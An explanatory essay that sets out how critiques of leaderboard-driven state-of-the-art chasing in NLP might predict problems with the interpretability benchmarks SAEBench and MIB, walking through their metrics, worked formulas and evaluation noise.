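# What critiques of state-of-the-art chasing in NLP predict for interpretability benchmarks

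## What is state-of-the-art chasing, and why would it matter for interpretability?

Critics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language, use "state-of-the-art chasing" to describe research whose main result is a record score on a shared test and which leaves little else of lasting value. Since about 2017, researchers in NLP and machine learning have argued that a field organised around such scores ends up with fragile rankings and gains that nobody can explain. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, gained standard tests in 2025, chiefly SAEBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). If the NLP critics were right about how competing for scores affects a field, their arguments should predict what goes wrong with these newer tests.

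### GLUE, from launch to replacement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that people use to compare methods. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a convenient example because the period in which teams competed on it was short and well recorded. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled its nine English tasks from existing datasets. In one task, a system judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In another, it decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. To enter, a team ran its system on the test data and uploaded the answers to a website, which scored each task and averaged the nine scores with equal weight. That average determined the team's place on the leaderboard, the public ranking of methods by score.

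The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best score reported so far on a benchmark. A baseline is a simpler or older method that a new one must beat for its gain to count. On the GLUE benchmark, the best baseline averaged 70.0 out of 100. To find out how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid crowdworkers to do the same tasks after 20 practice examples each, and measured a human score of 87.1. The SOTA at that point, in late May 2019, was 83.9, but by early July it had reached 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, cited that score as a reason for introducing a harder replacement. By the time of the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, a Microsoft system had also passed the human average on SuperGLUE, scoring 90.3 against 89.8.

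A GLUE average is a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly, in this case a general ability to understand English. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimise for it. This happens because a score depends partly on the quality of interest and partly on other things, such as regularities peculiar to the test data. The score and the quality may well move together while nobody is trying to raise the score, but someone who does try will use the easiest way to raise it, which may have little to do with the quality.

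GLUE included a partial check on this, a diagnostic set of 1,100 handwritten, labelled examples, each built around a phenomenon such as double negation. Results on this set did not count towards the GLUE average. The diagnostic score is a correlation coefficient, with 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for a perfect system. In 2018 the best baseline scored 0.28. A year later, the leading system had passed the human score on the main tasks, but on the diagnostic set models scored 0.42 and people 0.80. Models had therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between the 2018 baseline and people on that set.

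Some of that contrast arises because different groups set the human baselines. The 0.80 comes from NLP researchers and the 87.1 from crowdworkers with minimal training, so the diagnostic set had the stricter standard. The GLUE paper had also warned that the diagnostic set was not expected to reflect overall performance. In GLUE's favour, models' diagnostic scores rose by half in a year. Benchmark scores were still connected to the ability they were meant to measure, but they had risen well ahead of it.

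### The complaint

Critics of SOTA-chasing object to papers that report a new best number and little else, not to evaluation itself. Their main complaint is that the numbers keep improving while the explanations of why they improve get thinner. Reiter writes in *I dont like leaderboards* that he has seen a vast number of papers with small gains on leaderboard tasks and thinks very few of them are worth reading. In MIT Technology Review's *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*, Jesse Dunietz, a researcher who designed reading-comprehension tests, asked what the world gains when a massive network beats the SOTA by a point or two on questions that nobody needs answered.

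One criticism of state-of-the-art chasing is that it misdirects attention, so people remember who won but forget how. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluation conferences on text retrieval, participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results, and organisers compare whole families of methods. A round can therefore produce a general finding, such as that systems built on pretrained language models beat other neural networks, which beat traditional methods, rather than just the name of a winner, as a leaderboard would.

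State-of-the-art chasing also harms neighbouring disciplines. Linguists, lexicographers and psychologists used to take part in NLP conferences, but many no longer feel welcome there. Reiter adds that the field also neglects practical subjects, such as what users want from a system and how to maintain it as the world changes. The critics also fear a loss of credibility. People keep repeating claims of superhuman performance, which GLUE and SuperGLUE made easy to make, after the caveats are forgotten. Disappointment could then bring on another "AI winter", a long collapse in funding like the one that followed critical reports on machine translation and speech recognition in the 1960s.

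State-of-the-art chasing is unpopular, and critics blame its persistence on a lack of leadership and a decline in reviewing. From the mid-1980s, US government funders ran language-technology evaluations as part of long-term plans. Today a student is more likely to find a project on a website that lists datasets and top scores, and to choose whatever will succeed at the next conference. Conferences receive thousands of submissions, and organisers use software that assigns many of them to reviewers from outside the subject. Reviewers who cannot judge a paper's idea can still see which number in a table is highest, so reviewing also encourages researchers to chase top scores. The evidence for both causes comes more from the experience of people who have organised conferences than from measured comparisons. The argument about reviewing should still apply to interpretability, because its researchers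 submit to large machine-learning conferences under similar strain.

The complaint is still current. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for coding models. Its audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. It also found signs that all the models tested had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice in July, when the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, sees the same pattern in both reversals: developers adopt a static benchmark, scores climb towards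 the ceiling (from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-bench Pro), and a newer benchmark replaces it.

### What interpretability researchers want to know

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anyone with access to the model can print out every activation and arithmetic step, but the printout comes with no explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the numbers represent and how the model uses them to produce an answer.

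A language model that reliably continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" must represent somewhere that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can look for that information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. She collects activations from many sentences with singular and plural subjects, trains the probe to tell them apart, and tests it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

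To test whether the network uses a piece of information, she intervenes on its computation. Ablation means replacing part of that computation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and seeing what changes. She might take one component's output on "The key to the cabinet", insert it while the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", and check whether the preference for "are" weakens. After many such interventions, she may propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that she claims carries out the task. Here, the circuit would be the parts that detect the plural at "keys" and carry that information to where the model chooses the verb. She can test the proposal by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still prefers "are".

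Probes have the drawback that the researcher must think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of looking for concepts without naming them in advance. It is a second, smaller network whose job is to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is a number that sets how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training reduces the squared error between x and the sum, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one activation. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that one might be active only on plural subjects. But training optimizes only for accurate reconstruction from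 a few latents, which doesn't guarantee that they match concepts or anything else the model itself uses.

### Why scoring is harder here

GLUE scores a model against labels that people wrote after reading the sentences, and other readers can catch wrong labels. Interpretability benchmarks have no comparable labels for the inside of a language model, because nobody knows its true features (the concepts it represents) or its true circuits. Finding them is the purpose of the methods that a benchmark has to rank. Researchers can build small networks around a mechanism they chose and check whether a method recovers it, but success there is weak evidence that the method works on a model that learned from billions of sentences.

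So for real models every score is a proxy from the start. An SAE's score may measure how closely it reconstructs activations, or how well a probe performs using only a few of its latents. An SAE could reconstruct activations well with latents that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. A circuit's score may measure how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and a "circuit" that includes nearly the whole network will pass while explaining nothing. Benchmark designers know about these loopholes and add further measures to close them, but those measures are also proxies.

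Not knowing the right answers also makes a failure harder to detect. GLUE's diagnostic set could reveal a lag because its makers knew the right answers. An interpretability researcher who suspects that a score no longer measures what it was meant to has to check indirectly, for instance by running the method where there should be nothing to find. It is therefore as hard for a critic to prove that a rising score is meaningless as it is for a defender of the benchmark to prove that it reflects progress.

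### Six predictions

The NLP complaints can be restated as predictions about interpretability benchmarks, and for each there is something that would count against it.

Most gaps between competing interpretability methods will lie within the noise. Reiter points out that anyone who runs a thousand small variations of a system, or one system with a thousand random seeds, will get a few good results by luck. Even the GLUE baselines were each the best of three training runs. The prediction is wrong if researchers repeat the comparisons with new seeds and new samples of data and find that the methods keep their ranking and the gaps are well above the spread between runs.

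The choice of tasks will decide which method wins, a dependence that critics call the benchmark lottery. In GLUE's first table, the model with the best average lost the sentence-similarity task by five points to a model that ranked lower overall, so a suite with more tasks like that one could have ranked a different model first. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, passing a Claude Code entry at 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm had a good reason for the change, since some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the new ranking may be better. A ranking that barely changes when someone drops, adds or reweights tasks would be evidence against the prediction.

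The critiques predict that methods will score well on interpretability benchmarks even when the thing the benchmark is meant to measure is absent. In NLP, the usual cause was annotation artifacts, patterns left in a dataset by its construction that let a model guess labels without doing the task. GLUE checked its diagnostic set for such patterns with classifiers that saw only one sentence of each pair. Their accuracies were 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance with three possible answers, so the set passed. The equivalent check in interpretability is a control, a run without the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. If controls score near the floor and real runs score far above them, the prediction is wrong.

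Developers will fit their methods to the metric, and they don't have to cheat to do so. Reiter says that familiarity with the test data can guide authors towards approaches that are in effect tuned to it, even if they never train on it. A method would be evidence against this if it gained as much on tasks and measures published after it was finished as on the benchmark its developers had in mind.

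One prediction is that gains on interpretability benchmarks will shrink against strong baselines. The GLUE paper reports single-task baselines trained without adjusting the settings for each task, and warns that these models therefore do not generally represent the best available. That is reasonable when launching a benchmark, but a later team that beats such a baseline may have beaten only default settings. The prediction is wrong wherever someone else tunes the baseline as much as the new method was tuned and most of the gain remains.

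If interpretability follows NLP, authors who submit to its benchmarks will leave out why a method works and how much computation it uses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, grant that leaderboards helped to drive advances in NLP, but argue that by focusing on performance the field sacrificed compactness, fairness and energy efficiency, which it also values. Interpretability researchers might do better, because explanation is their subject. The prediction would be wrong if they routinely reported how much computation they used and showed which change to the method produced the gain.

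## How do SAEBench and MIB turn interpretability into a score?

SAEBench and MIB both appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders, while MIB scores methods for locating either the circuit in a model that carries out a task or the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information. The six predictions are about what happens when people compete for these scores, which depends on how each score is calculated.

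### The older yardstick

Before SAEBench, researchers who proposed a new kind of SAE usually defended it with a curve that plotted reconstruction against sparsity. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For reconstruction, they could report the squared error between an activation and the SAE's version of it, but a small error may still destroy something the model needs. The loss-recovered score is a check on that. The evaluator runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and lets the model carry on from there. If the reconstructions lack something important, the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The measure of how bad its predictions are is the cross-entropy loss H, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model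 gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss with the SAE's reconstructions in place, and H₀ is the loss when the evaluator sets the activations to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than zeros. Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95, which looks nearly perfect even though the loss has risen by a fifth. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much in this example that even a fairly poor reconstruction scores close to 1.

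*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) treats the sparsity–reconstruction curve as a necessary but not sufficient test, partly because of a thought experiment. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could keep a separate latent for every activation that occurs. It would have an L0 of 1 and reconstruct perfectly, so no other SAE could beat it on the curve, but it would only list the activations, without explaining them.

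Real SAEs have a milder form of the same problem, called feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears. But training rewards sparsity, and the SAE is sparser if the "short" latent also encodes the "starts with S" direction and the general latent stays off. The general latent then means "starts with S, except in 'short'". Absorption improves the curve but makes the dictionary harder to interpret.

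Karvonen and colleagues list ten recent SAE designs and say that most were attempts to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. SAEBench was therefore already a response to the problem Goodhart's law describes.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench keeps the loss-recovered metric and adds seven others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

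K-sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept that people have labelled, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a document. SAEBench passes each text through the model and the SAE and averages every latent over the text's tokens. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it, trains a probe on those k averages alone, and records the probe's accuracy on new texts. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts per task. Karvonen and colleagues tried k = 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to read when a single latent captures it. The SAE is trained without the labels, so a high score is evidence that it learned the concept without supervision. After publication, SAEBench gained a variant called sae-probes, which Chanin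 describes as the same idea with 113 datasets instead of five and a more careful way of fitting the probe.

The absorption metric uses first letters, because anyone can check what letter a token starts with. For each letter, SAEBench trains an ordinary probe on the model's activations and treats the direction that the probe learns as the true direction for "starts with S". It then uses k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for the letter. It adds further main latents only as long as each one raises the sparse probe's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03. Next it goes through the test tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly and looks for those on which the main latents fall short of the full "starts with S" signal while other latents make up for it. If the main latents contribute M along the true direction and the other latents contribute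 A, then the token's absorption score is:

A / (A + M)

With M = 1 and A = 3, other latents have absorbed three quarters of the feature. Tokens without absorption count as 0. SAEBench averages over all these tokens and reports one minus the average, so higher is better.

An SAE can do well on the absorption metric for a bad reason. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced the beta version of *SAEBench*, they reported that ReLU SAEs, the standard design, had relatively little absorption. By March 2025 they had improved their training recipe, and the same design had the most absorption of all. They believe the earlier result came from a high proportion of dead latents, which never activate. The score alone would not have shown this problem, which they found by retraining and then inspecting the SAEs.

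Automated interpretability is the only metric that involves reading the latents, and it uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to do so. For each of 1,000 latents, the model is given passages in which the latent was active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. It then gets 14 unmarked passages in random order and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Two of these are passages where the latent was most active, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activation, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions. Most random passages won't activate a typical sparse latent, so a model that always answered "none of them" would be right on about ten of the 14, or 71%. An SAE that scores 0.80 is only about nine percentage points above that baseline.

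### Scores based on intervention

The remaining four metrics involve changing latents and measuring the effect. RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, is a dataset about cities and Nobel laureates. SAEBench uses it to test whether one fact can be edited without changing related facts. For example, a model should continue "Paris is in the country of" with "France". SAEBench encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If the edit works, the model continues the sentence with "Japan" but still continues "People in Paris speak" with "French".

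SAEBench chooses which latents to copy by training a mask, which has an on–off switch for each latent, on 7,000 labelled examples and testing it on another 3,000. The final score is the average of a cause score, for how often the intended fact changes, and an isolation score, for how often the other facts stay the same. Doing nothing would score about 0 on cause and about 1 on isolation, so 0.5 is a more sensible floor than 0. Because the mask is trained on labels, the benchmark tests the SAE together with a supervised search through its latents, which isn't quite the same as testing what a person would find by browsing the dictionary.

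The unlearning metric is closer to a practical use. It tests whether ablating latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model without harming the rest of its knowledge. SAEBench compares how often each latent is active on a corpus of biology texts and on Wikipedia articles, discards latents that are too active on Wikipedia, and keeps the 10 or 20 that are most active on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents activates, SAEBench sets it to a large negative value. It then asks the model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as US history and computer science, using only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly however the options are ordered. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings, from two thresholds for discarding latents, two numbers of latents and four strengths of the negative value. It excludes any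 combination that brings accuracy on the unrelated subjects below 99% and takes the lowest biology accuracy among the rest, so an SAE's unlearning score is its best result in up to 16 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) to test more strictly whether a concept sits in a few latents. Pushing a few latents hard can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. But setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if the evaluator has found all the latents that carry it.

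SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Take short biographies of professors and nurses. SAEBench trains a probe to tell the professions apart on a biased set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe picks up gender as well as profession. On a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, its accuracy is poor. SAEBench then trains a second probe on gender alone, uses it to rank the latents by how much they contribute to the gender signal, and sets the top n to zero. If those latents hold gender and nothing else, the biased probe has only profession left to go on, and its accuracy on the balanced set should rise. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

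SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If these are 0.60, 0.74 and 0.95, the score is (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40. SAEBench repeats this for four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the Amazon pairs, the spurious signal is whether the review is positive.

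TPP applies the same idea to datasets without a built-in bias. SAEBench trains a separate probe for each of five professions, and likewise for each of five product categories. It finds the latents that matter most to the "dentist" probe, ablates them, and measures the accuracy of all five profession probes. Then it does the same for "attorney" and the others. If A_j is the normal accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_i,j is its accuracy after the ablation of class i's latents, then:

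TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_i,j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_i,j)

In words, this is the average damage to the intended probe minus the average damage to the others. If ablating the dentist latents typically costs the dentist probe 20 points of accuracy and the other probes 3, the score is 0.17. (The paper prints the subtractions the other way round, which would give good SAEs negative scores. The version here follows its explanation, in which a high score is good.)

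SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the evaluator removes. Karvonen and colleagues tried six values from 5 to 500 and emphasised 20, because a person could still examine that many latents by hand. They found that the architectures ranked in a similar order between 5 and 50, but not at 500.

### The first results from SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven architectures to compare them. The architectures differ mostly in how they keep the number of active latents low. ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of their latents, and P-anneal SAEs with a penalty whose form changes during training. TopK SAEs keep the k strongest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK SAEs keep k on average over a batch. JumpReLU SAEs switch a latent on only above a learned threshold, and Gated SAEs compute whether a latent is on separately from how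 strong it is. Matryoshka SAEs have a dictionary made of nested groups of latents. The smallest group must reconstruct the activation by itself, and so must each larger group that contains it. This encourages the early latents to stay general, because the smaller groups must reconstruct the activation without the more specific latents that come later.

Each SAE had a dictionary of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and one of six target sparsities. All of them were trained on 500 million tokens of the same text in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score. The activations came from a middle layer of two open language models, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Pythia-160M (160 million). On an ordinary gaming graphics card, the full suite takes a little under two hours per SAE, including 45 minutes for RAVEL.

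In the main result, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, although they were slightly worse than several rivals at reconstruction for a given sparsity. This holds for the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, within the usual range of L0. The March 2025 update by Karvonen and colleagues calls Matryoshka only "near best" on one of the five, sparse probing. On SCR and absorption, Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40%. A researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore have passed over the design that separated concepts most cleanly, which is good evidence that this measure was not enough by itself. It is less clear how far the result generalises. The advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. The metrics also disagree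 about the other architectures.

### Circuits in MIB

*MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, addresses the broader problem that researchers keep inventing interpretability methods without a common way to compare them. It divides what these methods do into two tracks. The circuit localization track tests whether a method can find the circuit for a task, and the causal variable localization track tests whether it can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result.

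Both tracks use four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". The arithmetic task is two-digit addition and subtraction. Researchers had already studied these two tasks closely. Mueller and colleagues added two little-studied ones, a simple multiple-choice task (MCQA) and the science exam questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The causal variable track also includes RAVEL. The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

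A circuit's score depends on how well the model does the task when only the circuit is working normally. MIB pairs each prompt with a counterfactual input, a changed version of the prompt with a different right answer. For the sentence above, it could be the same sentence with "Ann gave a book to" at the end, which makes the answer "Tom". MIB runs the model on the original prompt but replaces everything outside the circuit with the values that the model computed on the counterfactual input. It then measures m, the score the model gives to the right answer, "Ann", minus the score it gives to the wrong one, "Tom". The circuit's faithfulness is:

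f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is an empty circuit. With an empty circuit, the model in effect runs on the counterfactual sentence, so "Tom" is the more likely output. If m is 3 for the whole network and −3 for the empty circuit, a circuit with m = 1.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, since both give the share of the distance between a floor and a reference point. But faithfulness can easily go above 1. Some parts of a language model make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can favor "Ann" more strongly than the complete model does. A circuit with m = 5.4 would have a faithfulness of 8.4 / 6 = 1.4.

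Whether 1.4 is better than 1 depends on what a circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses. Some want the part of the model that performs the task well, and for them 1.4 is excellent. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and for them 1.4 is as bad as 0.6. MIB therefore has two circuit scores. A method also has to do well over a range of circuit sizes, so it gains little from a "circuit" that includes nearly the whole network. Developers submit either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component, from which MIB can build circuits of any size. If C_k is the method's circuit containing a fraction k of the network, then:

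CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model difference, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

A toy example shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose three methods are tested at sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, and the areas are calculated with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Method A has a faithfulness of 0, 1.4 and 1 at these sizes, so its CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95. Its distances from 1 are 1, 0.4 and 0, so its CMD is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

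| Method | f at size 0 | f at size 0.5 | f at size 1 | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

B beats A on CPR but loses to it on CMD. C reproduces the model exactly with half of the network, and it comes first on CMD but last on CPR. Three points give only a crude estimate of CMD, because they miss where the curves for A and B rise past 1, but a finer calculation gives the same order. If faithfulness never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR and the two scores always rank methods the same way. They can disagree only when a method's circuits score above the model, so a developer who wants a high CPR has a reason to look for such circuits.

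Faithfulness has no clear upper or lower limit on a real model. Mueller and colleagues therefore add a fifth model, from the InterpBench collection. Its makers trained it to contain a circuit they had chosen, so MIB can check a method's answers directly. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

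### Causal variables in MIB

In the other track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For addition, the hypothesis might be that the model uses the procedure children learn at school. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so you write 2 and carry the one, and the tens are 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The carried one is a causal variable, because changing it changes the answer. MIB calls the whole procedure a causal model. A method has to find where the language model represents the carried one.

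Probably no single number in the activation represents only the carry. Methods therefore use a featurizer, a function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates where single concepts may be easier to isolate. An SAE is a featurizer whose coordinates are its latents. The simplest featurizer leaves the activation unchanged, so its coordinates are the individual numbers, or neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that uses examples of the variable to learn which directions represent it. For each layer, a submission names an activation, a featurizer and the features that are supposed to represent the variable.

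MIB tests the claim with an interchange intervention. Take 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input. In the second sum the units add up to 7, so the carry is 0. The test then has four steps:

1. In the causal model, replace the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47. The units digit is still 2, but the tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer becomes 32.
2. Run the language model on both sums and apply the featurizer to the chosen activation in each run.
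3. Copy the features that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first, turn the result back into an ordinary activation, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the language model now answers 32.

If the language model still outputs 42, the features probably don't encode the carry, or at least the model doesn't use them for it. If it outputs 77, the method has copied far more than the carry. If the two sums were swapped, the correct output after the intervention would be 87. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such pairs for which the language model and the causal model give the same answer.

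This test is demanding because a method has to find something the model uses and leave everything else in place. A high score is hard to explain unless the features act as the carry. A low score is more ambiguous, because the method may have failed or the model may add without using a carry. This ambiguity matters less for comparing methods, since they are all tested against the same hypothesis, but it means the best achievable score is unknown. DAS generally did best on this measure, and SAE latents were mostly no better than plain neurons.

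### What the designers said about the risks

Both teams anticipated some of the problems that the NLP critics had described. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to combine SAEBench's metrics into a single score. One user may need readable latents and another accurate reconstruction, and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Any average would need arbitrary weights and could hide important trade-offs. GLUE's designers accepted that problem when they gave nine tasks equal weight. Without an average, SAEBench has no overall winner, which removes the most obvious target for state-of-the-art chasing. But it also means that developers of a new SAE can choose which of the eight metrics to report in their abstract.

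SAEBench recommends that developers train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and compare them with baselines trained in the same way. Many of the scores rise or fall with sparsity, so one SAE can score higher than another only because their sparsity differs. The paper also acknowledges that the metrics based on labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a model represents, and that no metric in the suite captures what researchers learn by studying latents by hand.

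Mueller and colleagues offer MIB as a stable standard, but they acknowledge that a benchmark is a claim about what matters. MIB's claim is that a good method precisely identifies the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. Someone who wants readable explanations, or findings that no hypothesis anticipated, could reject that claim and ignore the leaderboard. They also mention in a footnote the practice of hill-climbing, which means making small changes to a method and keeping those that improve the score.

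MIB splits its test data into a public set, on which developers can evaluate their methods, and a private set, which the organisers hold back. This makes it harder to fit a method to particular test examples, which is the danger that Reiter saw in familiar test data. It does not protect against fitting a method to the tasks, the language models or the formulas for CPR and CMD, because these are all public. Teams that entered a shared task based on MIB later in 2025 had access to them too.

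## Are the differences between methods larger than the noise?

Luck affects a benchmark comparison in two ways. First, training a network and evaluating it both involve random choices, such as the network's starting weights. These choices are determined by a number called the random seed, and changing it usually changes the score slightly. Second, the test questions are only a sample, and a method may do well because the sample happens to suit it.

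NLP and machine-learning researchers studied both problems well before interpretability had standard benchmarks. *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2017) examined how scores vary with the seed for neural networks that tag the words of a sentence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) did the same for systems that learn by trial and error. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) worked out when a test set is too small for a comparison to have statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real difference.

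The luck of the test sample is easy to estimate. If a method gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. If two equally good methods were each tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, their scores would differ by more than 2.6 points about one time in 20. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. No such formula gives the variation from random seeds, so researchers have to measure it by repeating the runs.

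### Noise from the evaluation

Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, did this for six of its metrics. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model. In his audit, he evaluated the same SAE repeatedly, and he trained two panels of SAEs and scored them at many points during training. He also used synthetic data with known features to test whether the metrics measure the right thing.

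For the repeated evaluations, Chanin ran each metric five times, with different seeds, on the same published SAE. It has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, a collection trained on Google's Gemma models. Because the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores is noise from the evaluation. The table gives some of the results, where "variation" is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

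| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| K-sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
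| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for a developer who evaluates two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the higher score means anything. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation s√2. With s known exactly, the usual 95% threshold would be 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 times s. But Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so he replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the value from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

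minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this only about one time in 20.

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the mean score is 0.094 and the threshold is 0.083. One run of each could therefore distinguish a rival SAE from this one only if the rival scored above 0.177 or below 0.011. With 20 latents removed, the number that SAEBench emphasised, the mean is 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so the threshold is about 0.06, which is larger than the mean score.

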